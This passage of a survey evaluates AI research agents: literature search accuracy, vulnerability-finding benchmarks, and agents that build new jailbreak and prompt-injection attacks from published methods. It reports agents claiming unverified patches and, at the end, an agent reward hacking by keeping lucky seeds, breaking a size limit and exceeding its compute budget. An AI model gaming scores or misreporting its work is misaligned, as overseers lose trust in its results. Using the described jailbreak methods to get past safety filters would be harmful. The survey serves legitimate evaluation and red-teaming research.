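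The details of a reference can be wrong even if the paper is real. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested models on formatted reference entries, which contain fields such as author and year. With web search, the models got 84.2% of the fields right overall but only 65% for recent papers, even though they searched for nearly all of the recent ones. Agents that look for new threats depend heavily on recent papers.

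In 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues had the agent PaperQA2 write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts graded a sample of statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing whether each statement came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia. The citations supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. Of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, 12 were reasoning errors and 10 were probably true but had the wrong citation.

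The agent did better than Wikipedia, but about one in seven of its cited statements still lacked support. In a report with 50 cited statements, about seven would be unsupported, and the reader would have to open the sources to find out which. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents link every important claim to the specific evidence for it. A reader could then check a claim in a minute instead of searching a 30-page paper for the relevant sentence, though the link wouldn't make the claim true.

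### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, made calibration a standard part of testing web agents. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find, and the agent must state its confidence with each answer. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) applied the same method to Chinese websites. DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 59% when it answered from memory and 65% when it could search. The paper describes this rise as consistent with BrowseComp's results. An agent that always claimed to be 90% sure but was right only 25% of the time would have an error of 65%.

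Access to evidence makes calibration worse, probably because a page that mentions the right names and dates looks like support even if it doesn't answer the question. *DualStake* (2026) offers some evidence for this. After each search, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in the evidence so far and in its answer. Agents without special training were usually overconfident, but their ratings of the evidence were better calibrated than their ratings of the answer. Training that rewarded agents for making both ratings match the facts improved calibration on eight sets of questions without reducing accuracy. Until agents are trained this way, it makes sense to ask them how good their evidence is as well as how sure they are of their answer.

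A finer confidence scale isn't necessarily more informative. PaperQA2 looked for contradictions between papers and rated each one from 0 to 10. Human experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions rated 8 and the same share of those rated 9 or 10. Each group had only 50 claims, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the ratings gave the experts no obvious help in deciding which claims to check first.

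### Contradictions and combined results

A contradiction between papers can be a lead for security research. If one paper reports that a defence stops an attack and another reports that it doesn't, the difference between their experiments may reveal a weakness. To test whether an agent could find contradictions, Skarlinski and colleagues rewrote LitQA2 questions as statements, half of them false, and asked the agent whether the literature contradicted each one. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the true statements, and 88% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it caught only about half of the false statements.

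The researchers ran the agent on 93 biology papers, where it found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts agreed with the agent 70% of the time, but they had already seen its reasoning and sources, which may have swayed them. In a stricter test, other experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing the agent's verdict. They agreed with one another on 75.5% of the claims and with the agent on 60.4%. The agent can suggest contradictions worth checking, but an expert has to judge whether they are real. Many of the contradictions have an innocent explanation, such as a later experiment finding a protein in parts of the cell that an earlier one had not examined.

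The amount of text a model is given also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models missed most of the contradictions within single papers when they read the full text. When given only the relevant sections, GPT-5 found 12 of the 13 contradictions that a human had identified, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano found nine. Two models also found contradictions that the human had missed, but some models invented a few. An agent that checks a paper section by section might therefore find more contradictions, provided that both conflicting statements are in the same section.

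Combining results from separate papers is a different skill, and LitQA2 hardly tests it because a single passage often contains the whole answer. *PaperArena* (2025) used questions that require reasoning across several papers and found a large gap between agents and human experts. *Inspire* (2026) comes closer to real discovery. It gives an agent an open research problem and checks whether the agent finds the earlier work behind a paper that later made progress on it. The agent can see only work published at least three months before that paper. Agents found single useful papers more readily than the full set. This is a serious limitation for threat research, where a danger may become apparent only when someone considers two harmless-looking results together.

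### When an agent says that nothing exists

In 2024, PaperQA2 looked very good at recognising gaps in the literature. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 42 statements about their own fields that, as far as they knew, no paper had addressed. The agent correctly answered "lack of evidence" for 98% of them.

An agent that always answered "lack of evidence" would score 100% on this test, so it also matters how often the agent says this when a paper does exist. The LitQA2 results hint at how often that happens. The same agent answered "insufficient information" to 21.9% of those questions, although only some were meant to be unanswerable. A fair test would mix questions with and without a published answer and count both kinds of error. AutoResearchBench includes 60 questions with no correct paper, but Li and Zhao left these out and used 540 others.

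The design of the search also affects the result. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) included 12 questions that its collection of papers could not answer. A system that combined two ordinary kinds of search declined to answer any of them. A system that also followed links between related concepts did worse, because it retrieved plausible, related passages that didn't answer the question. The first system's result is encouraging, but a system that wrongly answered one in five such questions would still decline all 12 about 7% of the time. The collection was also closed, so the researchers knew for certain that it didn't contain the answers.

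Nobody has that certainty about the open literature. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, tested its own search of two large databases against papers its author already knew were relevant. The search returned more than 126,000 records and still missed about one known paper in seven. Many of the missed papers did not use the field's usual terms. A paper describing an earlier version of a "new" attack is likely to lack those terms too, perhaps because its authors worked in another field or wrote before the current name existed.

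In the previous section's example, a failed search raised the chance that an idea was new from 50% to 83%, because the search would have found an earlier version 80% of the time. If the agent recognised the earlier paper only a quarter of the time, about the rate in Li and Zhao's test, a failed search would raise the chance to 57%.

The agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) searched faster and more widely than the researchers could, but under a strict rule that a search counts only if the agent retrieved and read the source. A claim that nothing exists should therefore come with the queries, the databases, the dates and the papers the agent opened, so that another researcher can try the synonyms it left out.

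### Misleading sources

The errors described so far are the agent's own, but an agent can also mislead the reader by accurately reporting a source that is wrong.

Retracted papers are the simplest case. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. A model's memory is therefore almost useless for identifying retracted papers, so a harness should look up each important paper's status online.

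Published papers also contain invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references can't be found because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how much the share of unfound references had risen since before language models were in common use. They estimated that four large collections of papers would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By that August, the rate of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 1.91% on SSRN, its counterpart for the social sciences.

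Those rates are low, but the invented references are spread thinly across many otherwise normal papers, which makes them hard to avoid. Peer review removes few of them. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts reviewed each paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. An agent that copies a reference from such a paper without opening the cited work can repeat the error.

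Text written by language models seems to be part of the cause of invented references. In Zhao and colleagues' data, papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more of them. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the main claims of those papers are less accurate. Still, several papers repeating the same claim may be weaker evidence than they appear if their authors all got it from similar models and didn't check it.

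Planted text is worse because someone writes it to deceive. An attacker who knows what an agent is likely to search for can publish a page with a false claim, and the agent may cite it without recognising that it is false. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that the citation then helps the attacker. Readers check few of the dozens of citations in a report, so the accurate ones make the false claim more credible. A link checker won't flag the attacker's page, because the page opens normally. The attacker can also show one version of the page to the agent and another to human visitors, so a reviewer who follows the link may never see what the agent read. Saving a copy of each page when the agent reads it would preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to judge it.

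A study may be real, honest, correctly cited and not retracted, but still be unsuitable for a question because it concerns the wrong patients or lacks a proper comparison group. One part of *LABBench2*, by Laurent and colleagues, tests whether models can explain why studies that expert panels excluded from medical reviews were unsuitable for the review question.

### Graders, answer keys and open questions

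A program can check whether an agent chose option C or named the right paper, but it can't easily grade a ten-page report. Many benchmarks therefore use another language model as the judge. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested 57 agents on 11 benchmarks, six of which used model judges, including the one for long cited answers. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects results from several tests of research reports. On one of them, DeepResearch Bench II, the best deep research agents in the comparison scored about 40 out of 100 for recalling the expected information.

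Such scores depend on the judge's accuracy. Li and Zhao had a model grade all 2,700 of their agents' answers a second time, and it reproduced every original label. The grading was consistent, but a judge can make the same mistake twice, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that they haven't established its validity. Comparisons with experts give mixed results, so a judge that does well on one kind of question may not do well on another. In the study of contradictions within papers, models also rated each paper's overall reliability, and their ratings were about as close to the experts' as the experts' were to one another. In the stricter test of contradictions between papers, PaperQA2's judgments were clearly further from the experts' than the experts' were from one another.

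Expert graders avoid this problem but may reward other qualities. In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared an agent's answers with 108 written by other experts. They preferred the agent's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% when it used a small model trained for the task. The paper attributes this to the agent's answers being more comprehensive and better organised. Both qualities are useful, but a reader can judge them without checking the sources.

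Known answers also leak into training data and search results. *Aviary* (2024) notes that 199 of the 248 LitQA2 questions are public, so a recent model may have seen most of the test in training. Bragg and colleagues limit their search tools to papers from before a fixed date. This keeps later discussions of the answers out of the results but doesn't remove what a model has memorised.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much models can answer from memory on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents (*Self-Evolving Search Index*, 2026). Without any search, the models got an average of 26.1% of the questions right in at least one of four tries. When they could search the collection, but every document supporting the right answer had been removed, all of them did worse than they had from memory alone. A good researcher who finds nothing useful keeps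 a well-founded belief, but these agents gave up correct answers after reading irrelevant documents. The result also suggests that some of their success in ordinary tests comes from using search to confirm answers they already had in memory.

That habit would be particularly harmful on an open question, where there is no correct answer to remember. The agent also can't assume that a paper with the answer exists, so it has to decide when to stop searching. Even *Inspire*, which starts from open problems, scores an agent against the approach that one group of researchers later took. An agent that found a different and better set of papers would get a low score, and someone would have to carry out the research to learn that the papers were better.

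## How well agents find software flaws when the answer is known

A program can often confirm a software flaw by triggering it, so tests of flaw-finding agents rely less on human or AI judges than tests of literature agents do. The tests differ in how much information the agent gets in advance, which explains much of why strong systems score 97% on one and 22% on another. Many of the tests also don't count false alarms.

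### From source code to a confirmed flaw

Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH), which Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, uses to search source code. An agent works out what the software is for and marks folders to skip, such as those containing tests. Other agents study areas such as login and permissions. Their notes become a threat model, a description of how an attacker could reach the program and what its protections are supposed to prevent. A Mandiant consultant checks the threat model before the search continues, because an error in it would carry into every later step.

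Agents running on a small, cheap model then read every file in scope and list the entry points, where data comes in from outside. One entry point might be a shop's web page that shows an invoice when a customer types its number. For each entry point, another agent gathers the related code, such as the permission check, which may be several files away.

Specialised agents then propose possible flaws, or hypotheses. One considers whether a customer could read someone else's invoice by changing the number. Another follows the number through the program to see whether an attacker could use it to send commands to the database. These agents barely check their ideas because their job is to produce many of them. The consultant sets a filter that removes low-confidence ones.

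Several agents judge each remaining hypothesis. They run at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied, so they are less likely to reason the same way. Another agent weighs their verdicts and then confirms the flaw, declares it disproven, or rejects it for another reason, such as not fitting the threat model. Using several judges should catch mistakes that a model makes only some of the time, but judges that run on the same model may still share a misunderstanding. The final check avoids this problem because a consultant tries to exploit each confirmed flaw in running software and discards any flaw whose exploit fails.

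By August 2026, Mandiant had used AVDH for ten months and produced tens of thousands of findings from tens of millions of lines of code. Twelve of the flaws had received CVE numbers. In one investigation of stolen source code, AVDH took two days to find more than 100 critical flaws, all of which Google Cloud describes as true positives. AVDH is clearly useful, but its precision and recall can't be calculated from these figures, because Google Cloud doesn't say how many findings passed the consultants' checks and nobody knows how many flaws AVDH missed.

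### Past fixes as literature

Records of earlier flaws are often the most useful literature for an agent that looks for software flaws. A public advisory describes what went wrong, and the fix shows which lines the maintainer changed. Programmers tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so an agent can look for variants of a known flaw in other programs.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, automated this at IBM. They started with 19,325 serious flaws made public between 2022 and 2026 and traced 2,710 of the fixes, which their system turned into 1,033 search rules. One rule came from 13 flaws in Python projects. In each case, the code passed text from outside to the operating system without making it safe first. An ordinary program lists every place in the new code that matches a rule and discards the obviously harmless ones. An agent then checks whether an attacker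 could control the text in each remaining place, and the system tries to trigger any flaws the agent doesn't rule out.

The agents reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs, and the system obtained evidence from running code for 644 of them, or 22%. That figure isn't the precision, because some of the other findings may be real flaws in software that the system couldn't get running, and some of the 644 are crashes without a working exploit. An earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite gives a better idea of precision. It flagged 22,568 possible violations of 135 rules in the Linux kernel, and reviewers confirmed 246 of the 400 they checked, or about 62%.

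This kind of search leaves out one-off design mistakes, which have no earlier fix to learn from. A variant may be new to the program where the agent finds it, but it repeats a known kind of mistake.

### Reproducing a flaw from its description

The best-known test of these abilities is *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025). It has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, all built from flaws found by Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks (a method called fuzzing). In the standard version of the test, called level 1, the agent gets the unfixed code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. An automatic test then checks whether the input crashes the unfixed program but not the fixed one, which shows that the agent triggered the described flaw and not another.

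The best model without extended reasoning solved 17.9% of the tasks in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached 83.1%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced a score of 88.45% for MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that use several models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a pipeline much like Mandiant's, except that some agents argue for and against each suspected flaw and others try to build an input that triggers it. Several of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won the $29.5 million AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The competition ended in 2025, and Team Atlanta's winning system had found and patched real flaws in complex open-source projects without human help.

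A few weeks later, Microsoft reported 96.55% for MDASH, but the improvement was probably smaller than it looks, because Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* counts "any crash", including crashes caused by a different flaw from the one described. A leaderboard from August 2026, reproduced in TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, lists MDASH at 91.0%, which may be its score under the stricter rule. Wang and colleagues discovered nine previously unknown flaws by following up crashes from other flaws, but such crashes don't show that the agent could reproduce the flaw it was given.

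Microsoft gave three reasons for the 52 tasks that MDASH failed. In 34 of them, it couldn't build a working demonstration. In eight, it didn't identify the flaw, and in the other ten, it found the right flaw but dismissed it as a false alarm. In one of those ten, the agent that found the flaw had written only that there was a risk "if" some cleanup code freed a piece of memory. A newer model identified the line that freed the memory, so the checking agents had something specific to confirm.

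Newer models solved between 19 and 23 of the 52 tasks that MDASH had failed with older models. From this, Microsoft projected a score of up to 98.1%, assuming that MDASH would still solve all the other tasks. Retrying only the failures can raise the score but not lower it, and the older models might also have solved a few on a second attempt.

TrendAI, which sells security software, had the top score in August at 97.0%. Its system stores exploits that have worked before and reuses parts of them on related tasks. It holds more than 15,500 starting points from over 180 projects, and the company developed it over 60 rounds of work. About 30% of its solutions used only older methods such as fuzzing, with no AI model. This is a sensible way to build a security tool, but the score doesn't come from a held-out test. depthfirst, another security company, argues that differences between scores above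 90% may reflect tuning to the benchmark, because some of the remaining failures come from errors in the tasks or mismatched crash reports.

### Finding a flaw without a description

CyberGym gives the agent a description of what is wrong and often roughly where, which helps a great deal. In 82% of the cases where MDASH searched the wrong part of a program, the description was vague and named no file or function. When Wang and colleagues left out the description, the success rate of an agent using GPT-4.1 fell from about 9% to 3.5%.

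*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this harder problem, with 920 tasks from 139 projects. The agent gets the code but no description, and must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code without breaking the program's other functions. The researchers also checked whether the repair stopped the known crash, and separately tested agents that were given that crash at the start. Except in the last row, each agent had 90 minutes and $10 per task.

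| Model | Patched when given the crash | Found and patched any flaw | Found and patched the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The models were good at fixing flaws they had been shown, but much worse at finding a particular flaw. They usually found a different one, because real programs contain more than one flaw. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the security researcher David Brumley criticised benchmarks that assume a single flaw per program, since an agent can earn the whole reward by finding the easiest one. Neither of the last two columns measures recall, because an agent that can stop after one flaw hasn't shown how many it could find. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many as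 possible.

Removing the spending limit brought Claude Opus 4.6 from well behind GPT-5.4 to almost level with it, so a comparison of models on a fixed budget can mostly reflect differences in their prices.

These tests can't measure precision either. Every program in them has at least one flaw, and an agent loses only time when an input fails to cause a crash. In real use, some of those failed ideas would become false reports for a maintainer to read. Shi and colleagues examined 200 transcripts and found agents that claimed to have made a successful patch without verifying it. Both benchmarks also cover only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because those errors cause crashes that a program can detect. They leave out flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a shop showing customers each other's invoices.

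Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a newer comparison, covers both finding and patching flaws. As of 5 November 2026, the top model scored 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 77.98%, so models can still score somewhat higher.

### Flaws that the model may remember

A model may have read about a public flaw, or its fix, during training. Wang and colleagues tested whether this affected results by comparing how often models reproduced flaws made public before and after their training data ended. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and three other models showed almost no difference. But GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 newer flaws and reproduced just eight, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

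Shi and colleagues made the same comparison on their benchmark and got similar results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on older flaws and 18.8% on newer ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%, again not a significant difference. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agents' success, but it may explain some. The check also gets harder with time. Every flaw in CyberGym was public by April 2025, so it has no newer flaws on which to test a model trained on later data.

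Mandiant avoids the problem by testing AVDH on unpublished programs that Mandiant built and planted with flaws. The programs cover different languages and designs, and consultants confirm by hand that an attacker could reach and exploit each planted flaw. A grading agent compares AVDH's findings with the list of planted flaws and requires a precise match. If a finding matches nothing on the list, another agent decides whether it is a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody planted. A person reviews the grades. Mandiant repeats the test for each major version and averages the results.

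This design can measure precision and recall, although Google Cloud hasn't published the scores. Its main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, which people overlook for years. Mandiant could also end up tuning AVDH to its own test programs, but it says it reviews changes to prevent this.

Microsoft ran a similar test on a private device driver that it uses in job interviews. In a single run, MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. However, a system that finds 87% of such flaws would still find all 21 about one time in 20. The driver is also far more flawed than ordinary software, and precision usually falls when flaws are rarer.

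Microsoft tested MDASH on natural flaws by running it on old versions of two Windows components to see if it could find flaws that people had since confirmed. It found 96% of 28 flaws in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all seven in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. With only seven cases, a system that finds 65% of such flaws on average would have a one-in-20 chance of finding them all.

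The Windows code is private, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. But Microsoft had designed MDASH's agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, and had written an add-on specifically to build test files for clfs.sys, which it credits with part of the 96%. If the flaws used in the test also influenced the design, the results are somewhat too favourable. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many of the next flaws MDASH will find.

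All tests on known flaws are also biased, because they include only flaws that somebody managed to find. OSS-Fuzz found every flaw in CyberGym, so that benchmark favours flaws that random inputs can expose. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether scanners can rediscover flaws that AI systems found first, so it includes only flaws that AI can find. Recall is probably lower on flaws that nobody has found yet.

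### Tests that include sound code

To measure false alarms, a test needs code that looks suspicious but is safe. *RealVuln*, the benchmark that weights recall heavily, has 120 such examples and 676 real flaws in 26 Python projects. That lets it compare how often 15 scanners wrongly flag safe code, but its precision figures won't carry over to ordinary software because the projects are deliberately vulnerable, with about one flaw for every 30 lines. A tool that flagged every labelled example, safe or not, would have a precision of 85%.

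Pairs of nearly identical programs make a harder test. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) takes 500 flaws from public advisories and provides the code just before and after each fix. If an agent reports the same flaw in both versions, it probably reacted to the general look of the code without noticing whether the fix was there. The fixed version may still contain other flaws, so a reviewer can't assume every report about it is false.

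TrendAI cites a 2024 test by Ding and colleagues in which GPT-4 correctly judged only 12.94% of such pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a model can appear to recognise flaws when it is mostly recognising the kind of code in which flaws occur.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found the same mistake in better models. It gave Claude models small web programs to check. One program contained a function that looked as if it sent a user's text to a database, but it only printed the text and returned an empty list. The models reported a database flaw there in all 25 runs.

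### Running the same test again

The 25 runs were part of a study of how much an agent's findings vary when the same test is repeated. Tal and colleagues at Snyk, a security company, ran five configurations of Claude on ten programs, five times each. They compared the results with those of Snyk's own scanner, which gives the same output every time. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one.

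The study doesn't establish that real findings are stable across runs and false ones aren't. Snyk's scanner is an incomplete answer key. In another program, the models reported a database flaw in all 25 runs that the scanner had missed and that the researchers think is real. The scoring also exaggerates the difference in stability, because a match needed only the right type of flaw, while two unmatched reports counted as the same only if they named the same file and line. The false alarm about the printing function was as stable as any real finding, so a vote among repeated runs would have confirmed it.

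Repeating a scan, however, adds many unmatched reports. An average run produced 71, and five runs together produced 161, while the number of matched findings rose by at most 14%. The number of unmatched reports also varied widely between configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five distinct ones across all its runs, each of which appeared more than once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same effort produced 60.

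Flaws that reviewers have confirmed also vary between runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each model twice. Of the flaws confirmed in either run, between 35% and 83% appeared in both, depending on the model, and an average run found about 68% to 91%. This variation can make comparisons between harnesses unreliable. With GPT-5.5, one change to the harness led to five more confirmed flaws in one run and 17 fewer in the other. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each model three times on web plugins. No model was fully consistent, though Gemini came close.

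*AgentLens* (2026), a system that looks for flaws in AI agents, seems steadier. It found seven or eight confirmed flaws in each of five runs on the coding assistant Aider. But the runs all used the same map of the program and repeated only the later steps, and the flaws found may have differed from run to run.

The overlap between two runs also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose each run finds 67 real flaws and 35 of them are the same, which is close to the lowest overlap above. The second run then found 52% of the first run's flaws. If it also found 52% of all the flaws, there are about 128 in total, and the two runs together missed about 29.

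That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that each flaw has the same chance of turning up in any run. Some flaws are much harder for a model to recognise than others, and more runs may not help it find them. Shi and colleagues found that an agent that failed a task once nearly always failed it again. Success rates rose by five to seven percentage points when the agent got a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong.

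## Controlled experiments on agents that build new attacks from earlier work

In the tests described so far, agents looked for things that somebody already knew. A new attack on an AI model can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers compare it with earlier attacks on held-out cases. They also remove parts of the agent's system to learn which parts matter. In three such experiments, agents improved on published attacks, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the baseline.

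### From published papers to a working method

The oldest of the three experiments is *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which two agents share a library of attacks. One agent adds attacks based on research papers, and the other uses them to test AI models, a practice known as red teaming. The tested models date from 2024, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still a good example of how an agent can turn papers into experiments.

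The library starts with four attacks that people devised. The first agent searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, for the abstracts of jailbreaking papers from the past year. It scores each paper on how novel the method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly worked. Papers that score above a threshold lead to proposals. Some proposals adapt a published attack, while others combine principles from several papers into an attack that none of them contains. Each proposal follows a template that covers the weakness, why the attack should work, and how to implement and validate it.

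A model then writes the attack as a program and tests it on part of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. If fewer than 30% of the attempts succeed, the agent revises the program. Once an attack passes, the agent adds it to the library with its success rate. The agent added eight attacks this way. For each new request, the second agent chooses from the library, using a record of how often each attack and each combination has worked.

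The scoring step relies on abstracts and on results that authors report about their own methods, and the agent can't verify either by reading. The trial on HarmBench corrects some of these errors, because a paper with exaggerated claims should produce an attack that fails. But a good idea with a modest abstract never reaches the trial, so the trial can't correct that error. The trial also doesn't measure novelty, which here means only that an attack differs from those in the library.

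In *Claudini*, human researchers searched the literature and implemented 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026. Each method is a program that automatically searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. These methods need full access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run them directly on a private model. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, started from these programs and their results and developed new variants in a loop like Karpathy's.

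The score in this loop, called the loss, falls as a model becomes more likely to produce the output the method targets. Every method gets the same computing budget, counted in arithmetic operations, so none can gain an advantage by running longer.

### What a library of earlier methods is worth

The agent in *Claudini* reached a best training loss of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so these losses correspond to probabilities of about 89% and 12%.

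In the first version of the paper, a standard tuning program, which adjusts the settings of existing methods without changing how they work, reached a loss of 1.41. If the conditions were comparable, an agent without the library did worse than the tuning program did with it, so the agent's advantage came from combining its own skill with other people's work.

Most of the agent's gains came from recombining the published methods, though most of its versions only adjusted settings. When adjusting settings stopped helping, the agent added ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers considered these additions the main source of new ideas, but in the first two runs, none of the versions that introduced them beat the best recombination. The strongest method from a later run does include one of these additions.

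The researchers also gave the task to an agent running on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its best method was the same algorithm as one of Claude's best, with different settings. That two models found it makes the method more likely to be good but less impressive as a discovery, because the combination seems easy to find for anyone starting from the same library of 33 methods.

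The library may limit an agent's imagination as well as help it, but the researchers suggest another reason for the lack of fundamental novelty. Their agent could test only complete methods, while a human researcher would try half-formed ideas and examine why they failed. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. This is plausible, but testing it would require an agent that can experiment with incomplete ideas.

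A library also takes time to use. One GPT-5.5 run with a library processed 260 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and took about 19 minutes per experiment. When the same model started from a single earlier method, it processed 154 million tokens and took about four and a half minutes per experiment.

Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they varied the contents of AutoRedTeamer's library. Against Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 75% with only the four human-made attacks, 78% with only the attacks the agent added, and 82% with both. If they ran each version on all 240 test requests, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the seven-point difference is of borderline statistical significance. The paper's text also gives the last figure as 86%, and this four-point discrepancy is more than half the seven-point gain from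 adding the agent's attacks to the human-made ones.

The two results are compatible. Every version of AutoRedTeamer had several working attacks to combine, even after some were removed. The agent in *Claudini* lost most of its building blocks and had to produce a better search program without them.

### Beating earlier methods on equal terms

An agent's method may beat an earlier one because it was better tuned. To control for this, *Claudini* used the program Optuna to tune the 25 strongest earlier methods, with 100 trials for each. The agent had about 100 experiments, compared with Optuna's 2,500 trials. It beat Optuna's best training loss in its sixth experiment, and the 82nd version of its method had a loss less than a tenth of Optuna's best.

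The researchers then tested the methods on new targets and on five models, two of which the agent had not used in its work. Optuna's best settings had started to overfit the training targets. The agent's improvements carried over much better, and one of its methods had the lowest average loss across the five models. The exception was Llama-2-7B, where the tuned earlier methods did better, so anyone defending a similar model would have learned more from them. According to the first version of the paper, the agent had spent more than 40 experiments on that model, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure.

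Nine of the 33 earlier methods had components designed specifically for jailbreaking, and the researchers removed most of these components so that all the methods would be tested on the same general task. They warn that a method that ranks poorly in this comparison may still be strong in the setting it was designed for.

In a separate run against a safety filter, the agent's methods got past it on unseen requests more often than the earlier methods did. One of the agent's methods also succeeded in all 50 cases of a prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. This result was more surprising because the agent had developed its methods on random targets and unrelated models.

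The best competing method succeeded in 56% of cases in the first version of the paper and 82% in the revised version, which cut the agent's lead from 44 percentage points to 18. The revised paper does not explain the change. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the figures correspond to 28 and 41 successes out of 50, and a single method tested twice would rarely vary that much. The researchers may have added stronger competitors, tuned the old ones better or changed the test conditions. Better tuning would fit their warning that comparing a new method with untuned ones can make it look more original than it is.

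The agent's method still has a clear lead with the revised figure, which is safer to quote. The abstract of *Claudini* on the website of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, still gives 56%, so anyone who reads only the abstract will overestimate the improvement.

The researchers included the winning version in their main comparison partly because it had done well on this test, so the winner's curse may have inflated its score. The effect must be small, because another version, the one with the lowest training loss, succeeded in 98% of the cases.

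AutoRedTeamer's results are more mixed than the summary in its paper suggests. Zhou and colleagues compared it with seven other methods on four models:

| Model | AutoRedTeamer | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 14% |

AutoRedTeamer had a lower success rate on GPT-4o and tied on Mixtral, although a caption in the paper reports a higher rate on all four models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it doubled the 14% success rate of a human-written attack that was already in its starting library. GPT-4o judged which attacks had succeeded, including attacks on itself. The requests used to validate new attacks came from the same benchmark as the test requests, so the test may not have been fully held out.

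The claim that AutoRedTeamer needs 46% fewer model calls also depends on which method it is compared with. On Llama-3.1-70B it used 14 calls per request, while an older method used 26. Its strongest rival used only eight, but needed about 60,000 calls beforehand to build its strategies, while AutoRedTeamer needed 82. On these figures, AutoRedTeamer uses fewer calls in total for anyone testing fewer than about 10,000 requests, which would include most users.

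### When the agent games its score

In the run against the safety filter, the agent in *Claudini* lowered its training loss from about 5 to 1.19 through real improvements to its methods. After about 95 versions, it ran out of these and started to game the measurement. It tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest one. It exceeded a size limit. It also began each run from the previous run's best answer, which let it use far more compute on a problem than the budget allowed.

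These shortcuts reduced the reported training loss to 0.03, about 40 times lower than the best honest result, but they didn't help on held-out cases. The researchers labelled these versions as reward hacking because of how they achieved their scores.

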